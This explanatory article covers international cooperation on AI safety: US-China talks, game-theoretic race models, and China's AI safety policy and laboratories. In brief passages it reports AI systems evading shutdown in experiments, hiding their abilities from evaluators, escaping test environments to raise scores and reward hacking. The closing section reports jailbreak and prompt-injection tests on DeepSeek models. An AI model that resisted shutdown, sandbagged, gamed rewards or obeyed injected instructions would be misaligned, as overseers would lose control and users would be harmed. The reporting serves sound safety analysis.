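# International Cooperation on AI Safety and the Role of China

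## What is international cooperation on AI safety?

International cooperation on AI safety is the work that governments, scientists and companies in different countries do together to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. It ranges from joint scientific reviews to a treaty capping what developers may build, though such a treaty has so far only been proposed. Governments held their first summit on the subject in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The subject now also comes up at the United Nations and in meetings between the presidents of the United States and China.

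### The main terms

*AI safety* means research and practice intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. One example is training a detector to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the model's answers are honest. The term doesn't cover many other worries about AI, such as job losses or data centres' electricity use, although these are often on the agenda at the same summits.

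A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set of frontier models changes every few months. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the leading public model in late November 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, with 65 points on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests.

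An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone can run or change it. The strongest open-weight model on the same index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 47 points. Publication matters for cooperation because a model released in one country is available in every country, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty scientists from around the world, rated an open-weight developer's ability to curb misuse as "almost none". It rated the ability of a developer who keeps the parameters private to curb misuse as the maximum available, "but currently insufficient".

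An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might ask an unreleased model to break into a mock computer network and record how far it gets. Evaluations are weaker evidence than they may seem. The United Nations panel observed that the companies building frontier models also largely design the tests, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested.

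*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. One example would be an AI agent that copied itself to outside servers and kept working after its operators ordered a shutdown. The panel cited laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Experimenters can still switch off a system in a laboratory, so such results are a warning of loss of control but not yet an example of it.

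Since 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as its official name for all AI, while researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability. The American-Chinese "dialogue on super intelligence" is therefore about AI in general.

### Four things that "cooperation" can mean

"International cooperation on AI safety" can refer to at least four activities, which require very different things from a state. People who disagree about whether rivals can cooperate on AI safety sometimes have different activities in mind.

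Sharing research is the easiest form of cooperation. A government has to do little more than let its scientists travel, publish and sit on joint panels. This requires little trust, because readers can check an argument or repeat an experiment even if they distrust the author's government. The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the science on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it brings, had contributors from organisations including the Alan Turing Institute in London and Concordia AI in Beijing. In a Carnegie Endowment notice of the same title, Singer and Munga (2026) called it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date (Singer was a contributor). The United Nations panel also has members from rival countries, with two from the United States and two from China. Sharing becomes harder when the findings would also help someone build a stronger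 model or attack a computer system, because a government may well want to withhold them.

Agreeing on standards means settling what developers should test, how they should test it and what counts as a pass. Each state has to bring its own rules and laboratory practice into line with a common text, and perhaps accept results from foreign laboratories. This takes a fair amount of trust, because a common test is useful only if each country runs it honestly. Open-weight models make this somewhat easier, because any competent laboratory can repeat the test. The United Nations panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions, and noted that developers set their own danger thresholds without outside verification. Many governments also lack the staff to assess a frontier model. One proposal came in July 2026, when the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology,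 a state research institute, called on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation skills and test materials (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

Warning each other of incidents requires a government to admit quickly to a rival that something has gone wrong, possibly before it knows what. The sender must trust the receiver not to exploit the weakness or leak the news, and the receiver must believe that the warning is true. However, an incident channel (an agreed line for such warnings) doesn't restrict either side's research, and either side can stop using it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. The American broadcaster VOA noted in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, did not say whether the channel was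 working when he described the plans on 10 November.

Limits on development are the most demanding form of cooperation. A limit might be a pause, a ceiling on the computing power that goes into one model, or a rule that no company may release a model before it passes a test. A state that accepts a limit gives up something it could have done, and if its rival cheats, it may find out too late. Limits therefore need either a lot of trust or good verification, meaning ways to check that a party does what it promised. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead China, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes this argument and reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.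 If that is typical, a bigger American lead would not by itself make limits acceptable, because the lead people consider necessary could grow too.

The political mood does not favour limits either. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV, *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). President Xi told him the same day that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two remarks do not necessarily conflict, because the governments can exchange warnings and testing methods without either accepting limits on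 what its companies build.

In practice the four activities overlap. An agreement between two governments on how to test models before release is a standard, and it also becomes a limit if they agree not to release models that fail. Not every limit needs much trust, since a state may readily promise not to do something it never wanted to do, and rely on its rival's self-interest to keep its side of the agreement. The plans Bessent set out, as VOA summarised them, covered the incident channel and exchanges of information on pre-release evaluation and human control, with no mention of a ceiling or a pause.

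### Tracks 1, 1.5 and 2

Diplomats sort such talks into numbered tracks by who takes part, with higher numbers for talks further from government. In track 1, officials speak for their states. Because they can make commitments, they tend to keep to agreed positions. A meeting between Trump and Xi is track 1, and so are the working talks that prepare for it.

Track 2 dialogues involve only experts outside government, such as professors, company researchers and retired officials. They can try out ideas and admit doubts that a serving diplomat could not, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023.

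Track 1.5 talks bring together serving officials, usually attending in a personal capacity, and outside experts. Organisers of unofficial talks often apply the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Tanner and colleagues followed the rule in their summary of a July 2026 AI policy dialogue, in which unnamed "participants" disagree about whether a recent United Nations meeting achieved anything.

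The labels fit some people better than others. Scientists at a Chinese state university or a US national laboratory are not officials, but they are not wholly independent of the governments that fund their institutions. This can be an advantage, since someone who advises a ministry can bring ideas from unofficial meetings into official ones.

### Why the United States and China dominate the subject

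Frontier AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, and two countries have most of it. According to the United Nations panel, in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China held 15%, and all other countries together held 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the panel's findings (UN News, 2026). A limit on frontier AI development that left out either country would miss much of that development.

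The 75% and 15% shares are based on where the machines are located. Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, so China's share understates the computing power Chinese developers have had access to. American rules of 16 November 2026 restrict this remote access, so the difference may shrink. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 to 1, while the panel's shares give a ratio of 5 to 1. The two ratios are based on different counts and are not directly comparable.

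Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months, by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding when an American model first reached it. The latest overall estimate, published by 80,000 Hours in late 2026, is six and a half months across dozens of tests. Older and narrower estimates are similar. The research institute Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer security skills, and puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

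Other figures seem to conflict with the estimate in months. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3%, as Mint reported in *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure comes from a single test, LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. When the best models all score near the top of a test, a two-point difference can represent many months of progress. The Artificial Analysis scores of late November, 65 and 47, differ by 28%. Because these percentages depend so heavily on the choice of test, the estimate in months is the better guide, though it also depends on which tests are averaged.

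The gap can also change. Based on computing power alone, researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind. The actual gap is smaller, and much of the difference may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. Tom's Hardware forecasts that tighter defences against it, together with the new chip rules, will widen the gap to as much as nine months.

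American AI models are about half a year ahead of Chinese ones, and Washington wants to protect that lead. Because the gap is so short, a dangerous ability in an American model is likely to appear in a Chinese one before long, quite possibly one with open weights.

Countries other than the United States and China also play a part. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC each dominate a step in making advanced chips, and several other governments have hosted the main summits.

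### Timeline

- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park; the United States and China both sign its declaration.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **May 2024:** South Korea and Britain host the second AI summit, in Seoul.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Biden and Xi agree in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
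- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- **July 2026:** The United Nations holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva.
- **July 2026:** Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai.
- **September 2026:** Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Washington; their governments agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
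- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year.

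## Why would rival states cooperate on safety?

Rival states have a reason to cooperate on AI safety because an AI accident in one country can harm people in another. In 2026 Australia said that an agent from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Criminals could also use a Chinese company's open-weight model to write malware that attacks American hospitals, or a stolen American model to attack Chinese ones. Each state therefore gains when the other tests its models and guards them well. Senior Chinese and Western scientists called AI safety a "global public good" at a meeting in Venice in 2024, according to Gardels in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it, so people tend to supply too little of it.

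Precautions also slow AI development, because tests delay releases and computing power spent on safety research can't go into building a stronger model. A state that takes precautions on its own bears the whole slowdown, gets only part of the benefit, and may fall behind a rival that skips them.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three companies competing to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes them 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule designed to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company slowed down, its rivals would slow down only partly and the risk would fall much less. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario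 and doesn't present them as estimates, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

There is weak experimental evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward in a race, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. People chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and neither of the study's preregistered hypotheses was supported. The effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. A setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people behave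 when their risk-taking endangers a rival.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose either to race or to be careful, which means testing thoroughly and delaying risky models. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the rival's mirror them.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

A state that races while its rival is careful gets 3 rather than 4, because the higher risk of an accident that would hurt it too outweighs the lead it gains. A state therefore does best to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful (4 against 3), and to race if it expects its rival to race (2 against 0).

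Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Being careful gives the state 4p on average, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3. A state that thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will be careful will therefore race, even though both states would be better off if both were careful. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

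If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first country to build a certain system would dominate the other, racing beats care whether the rival is careful (5 against 4) or racing (2 against 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2 each, though they could have had 4 each by taking care. Reassurance about the rival's intentions does not help, because a state that was certain its rival would be careful would still race.

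Suppose the lone racer's payoff is 3 again, but a careful state facing a racer now gets 1 instead of 0. If p is the probability that the other state is careful, care has an expected payoff of 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing still has 2 + p. Care is then the better choice when p is above 1/2, down from 2/3.

In practice, several things could make it less costly to be the only careful state. Faster tests would delay its models less. Early warning that the rival was racing would let it stop holding back sooner, and stronger computer defences would limit the damage from the rival's accidents. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this "low exposure". They wrote about companies, but the other changes they list would work for states as well, and in this example a one-point change in any of them also brings the threshold down to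 1/2:

- Mutual care could be worth more (5 rather than 4), for example if joint research made both countries' models more reliable.
- Racing alone could be worth less (2 rather than 3), for example if other countries refused to buy untested models.
- Mutual racing could look worse (1 rather than 2). Incidents might have this effect, such as the one in July 2026 when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

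Askell and colleagues also point out that trust and payoffs affect each other. If a state can see that its rival now has more to gain from being careful, it has more reason to trust that the rival will be careful.

### Which game are the United States and China playing?

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. A state would only race if it expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it, and a rival might go to war to stop the project. Their example assigns a payoff of 10 to mutual cooperation and 1 to mutual racing. The printed table gives 2 to a lone cooperator and 0 to a lone defector, which contradicts their text, so the two numbers were presumably swapped. With that corrected, cooperating is the better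 choice if the probability that the rival cooperates is above 1/9.

Others are less sure. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, find that the answer depends mainly on how bad leaders think a loss of control would be. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a pause carries none. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, their formulas give two thresholds:

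- If a loss of control is less than about 0.8 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between about 0.8 and 2.2 times, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- Above about 2.2 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, also takes account of what states believe about the costs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

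Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the founding of AI safety institutes. Such evidence is better at showing that the public is worried than that presidents are. Most of it dates from 2023 to 2025, before President Trump vowed to oppose efforts to "stifle" AI. Two of the authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

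### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each competitor choose how careful to be, whereas a state in the worked example is either careful or not. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

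A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway, and with n equally placed teams this loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

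The next table shows the chance of disaster under other conditions, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 1. At that value, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as by moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
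| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams make it more dangerous. More surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to stay in contention. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so at e = 1 a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't tell whether they need to cut corners, so they settle on a moderate level of safety.

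This complicates cooperation, because inspections and exchanges can reveal how far a rival has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but harder when they learn they are close. An American lead of about half a year could count as close or far apart. In the 2013 model, though, the teams learn about each other's capability. Exchanges about testing methods or incidents need not reveal much about that, and they may build trust and so lower enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend.

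The results also depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one finish, that the first AI is decisive, and that the teams cannot make agreements. If countries instead keep overtaking each other for years, a state that cheats may later lose its rival's cooperation, which gives it a reason for restraint that the model leaves out. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for all competitors. If accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen, each state has more reason to be careful itself but less reason to care about its rival's precautions.

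### The case against cooperation

Many sceptics point out that rivals care about their relative position as well as their own welfare. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, warned that a one-sided American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation (reported by VOA). In the worked example, suppose each state subtracts from its own payoff a fraction w of its rival's. Mutual care is then worth 4 − 4w to each state, while racing alone is still worth 3, because the careful rival gets 0. Once w exceeds 1/4, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so even fairly mild rivalry turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

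Rival states have a reason to cooperate on preventing disasters that would leave neither ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers of racing: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. If people lose control, neither state gains on the other. The same is true of other catastrophes that would strike both countries. The argument is much less convincing for ordinary accidents and misuse, which may well hurt one rival more than the other.

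Another worry is that a country could promise to slow down and carry on in secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him, as quoted in the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Gan cites Fudenberg and Koh's work on two competing firms, in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

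Katzke and Futerman argue that checks don't need to be perfect. In a trust dilemma, a state wants to cheat only if it expects its rival to cheat, so checks only have to raise its confidence that the rival will comply above the threshold, which is 2/3 in the worked example. They add that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that a rival could easily observe, though they concede that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, could change this. Their argument fails if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state would then gain from undetected cheating, and checks would have to be good enough to make punishment likely. Checks can also expose military secrets, so states may refuse the most effective ones. These problems matter far more for limits on development than for incident warnings.

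China could also use safety talks to win relief from export controls. If Washington wants the talks more than Beijing does, Beijing can demand concessions for taking part, most obviously access to advanced American chips. Relief would narrow the American lead, and in the race model a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrower. The best answer is that a state shouldn't have to make concessions for something that benefits both sides. If an incident channel is worth having, China has its own reasons to want it, and American officials can refuse to discuss chips in the same talks. That separation would be harder to maintain in talks on limits to computing power, because such limits would involve counting chips. Some people propose a deliberate "chips for safety" bargain, which would abandon the separation altogether.

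Finally, some argue that a secure American lead is safer than any agreement, because a country well ahead of its rival has time to stop and test. Amodei called in 2024 for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase Katzke and Futerman quote. In September 2026 he made the similar argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, but he also called for global cooperation, so he evidently doesn't regard a lead and cooperation as alternatives.

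The race model supports part of this, since the leader's safety level rises with its lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also supports part of it, finding that a lagging state won't use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. China today probably meets neither condition.

A lead also makes a country safer only if its companies use it to take precautions, and competition pushes American companies to use it to move faster. Trying to make the lead decisive is risky too, because China might sabotage or attack a project it saw as a threat to its survival. Rendall and colleagues consider this possible but find it hard to imagine either country going to war over AI research that still looked harmless. More fundamentally, a six-month lead gives American developers time to test their own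 models but does not make Chinese models any safer when they reach the same level. The United States would still depend on Chinese developers to be careful.

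## How seriously does China treat AI safety?

Chinese officials now warn publicly about losing control of AI, and several Chinese laboratories check their models for dangerous abilities. But China's binding rules mostly concern the content that chatbots produce and the people who use them. In a July 2026 DigiChina *Forum* on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that China so far "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general-purpose models on which applications run.

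### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The cover of China's main policy document on the subject, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), translates it as "safety" in the English title and "security" in the name of the committee that wrote it, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses both words in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

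Officials can therefore use *anquan* to cover many concerns that have little to do with AI safety. In the framework, TC260 warns of models that deceive their testers, but it also classes foreign export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain. The framework's risks also include threats to the state's ideology and the loss of cultural diversity, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews. If Beijing offers to discuss AI *anquan*, it may expect American chip restrictions to be on the agenda.

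Much of the regulation concerns political content. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to evaluate their services, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. Under TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Other risks on the list, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to a Western regulator.

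China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that key parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This is a fair objection to exporting Chinese standards wholesale, but a weaker one to working with China on, for example, keeping models from helping to make nerve agents, an outcome neither government wants.

### What the state says

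Official statements have become more specific since 2023. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the foreign ministry called for technology to prevent AI risks and supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an AI safety supervision system. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", so the leaders may not have had frontier risks in mind. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. It had detailed safety proposals, but how China would carry them out was unclear, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's Shanghai conference. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.)

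At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, President Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina collection, called this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubted that he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers, because a Party journal had just published an essay in which human control also included preserving human judgement and power. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) urged leading AI companies to proceed "with prudence" and fit their models with guardrails. Most of its fifteen points covered other topics, such as energy, data and help for developing countries.

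The most detailed official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the first version in 2024, the second in 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). The second version added the aim of keeping AI under human control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in an official commentary that China Daily reported.

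Version 3.0 goes further. In the preface, TC260 notes that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether they will lose control of its speed and direction. A section on unexpected behaviour describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to raise their scores. An appendix on AI agents recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, according to OhmyNews.

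TC260 also acknowledges that others can strip the safeguards out of open-weight models and that the developer can't repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders can't easily check how their safeguards work. The framework calls for internationally agreed norms on catastrophic risks, but the same paragraph makes the innovation and development of AI the "first priority", even as it gives development and safety equal weight.

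### What the law requires

The framework is guidance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that version 2.0 was not binding, though it might preview later standards and regulations, and version 3.0 is the same kind of document. The table compares the framework with the main binding rules.

| Rule or document | Year | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | 2021 | Yes | How platforms choose what users see |
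| Rules on "deep synthesis" | 2022 | Yes | Labels on deepfakes and other synthetic media |
| Rules on generative AI | 2023 | Yes | Political and other harmful content |
| Rules on human-like AI services | 2026 | Yes | Companion chatbots, especially for children |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 2026 | No | A wide range of risks, including loss of control |

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They ban AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Platforms hosting chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users must send the regulator a security assessment. Before the rules took effect, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stopped letting users create their own chatbot characters, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. Chinese regulators can evidently make the largest companies withdraw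 a popular feature within months, so the absence of strict rules on frontier models is due more to choice than to a lack of power.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the regulator has been slow to make new binding rules since 2023 and has instead exerted influence through TC260's annual updates. TC260 made AI agents one of its six priorities for safety standards in 2026. Its report on agents proposes eight new standards, including some for security tests and systems in which several agents work together. Concordia AI found that the report mainly addresses near-term problems such as data leaks, though it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

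According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, China had also introduced export controls on AI by late October 2026, but these did not mean the end of open-weight models. Safety may not be the main motive. When the Chinese press discussed restrictions in July, Arcesati thought the restrictions might equally reflect fear of losing valuable know-how.

### What is CnAISDA?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and represents the country abroad. The idea of a Chinese institute gained support after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes. Chinese experts at a Beijing conference in June 2024 said they would welcome one of their own. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some put up websites that purported to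 represent a Chinese institute. The government didn't choose between them. CnAISDA, which debuted in Paris in February 2025, is a network that includes several of these groups.

The network's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry. The network's best-known figures are Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao, policy scholar Xue Lan and former vice minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying. Yao and Xue have both put their names to public warnings about extreme AI risks.

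CnAISDA can speak for China at international meetings, bring its members together and advise the government. In July 2025 it hosted the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on AI safety. Singer and colleagues studied it that year and found few signs that it was doing domestic work. It does not test models itself, whereas the British and American institutes test them for dangerous biological and computer-security abilities. Those institutes are also government bodies with their own staff, while CnAISDA's exact relationship to the government is unclear and it uses Tsinghua's telephone number and address.

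Some members of CnAISDA test models, including for chemical weapons advice, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge. A foreign institute that wants to compare test methods would probably learn more from Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT than from CnAISDA itself. Companies register to take part in CAICT's safety assessments (Ding, in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so a company that fears a bad result can presumably stay away.

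### What the laboratories do

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them, and be more open about what their models can do. Scott Singer, quoted by the China Media Project, saw "a surprising consensus" with American developers. The commitments carry no penalties, and a company can keep most of them without withholding a model.

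In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written with Concordia AI. The framework sets two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and restricted release. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, at which the developer should stop deployment or development until the risk comes down. In a companion report, the laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, from cyberattacks to self-replication. None crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. These results date from July 2025, several generations of models ago.

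The clearest case of a Chinese company slowing a release for safety came in August 2026, when Zhipu (now Z.ai) launched GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing its weights because of the model's hacking capabilities. The company said it had added safeguards against malicious requests, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The delay gave defenders time to fix weaknesses, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

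Other companies also did some safety work that autumn. Concordia AI's October briefings covered curbs on offensive hacking in Moonshot's Kimi, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it.

### How Chinese models perform in safety tests

Tests by outsiders have found weak safeguards. In *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers from the American company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania picked 50 harmful requests at random from a standard set and used an automated method to get past the models' refusals. DeepSeek R1 failed to block any of them. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%, but Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, failed to block 96%. Poor safeguards were therefore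 not unique to a Chinese developer, and the sample of 50 requests was small.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a larger test, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The center also planted instructions in the material that AI agents were working on, to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as those running on the American models. The center belongs to a rival government and presented its results in terms of competition, so independent replication would be useful, and it is possible because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

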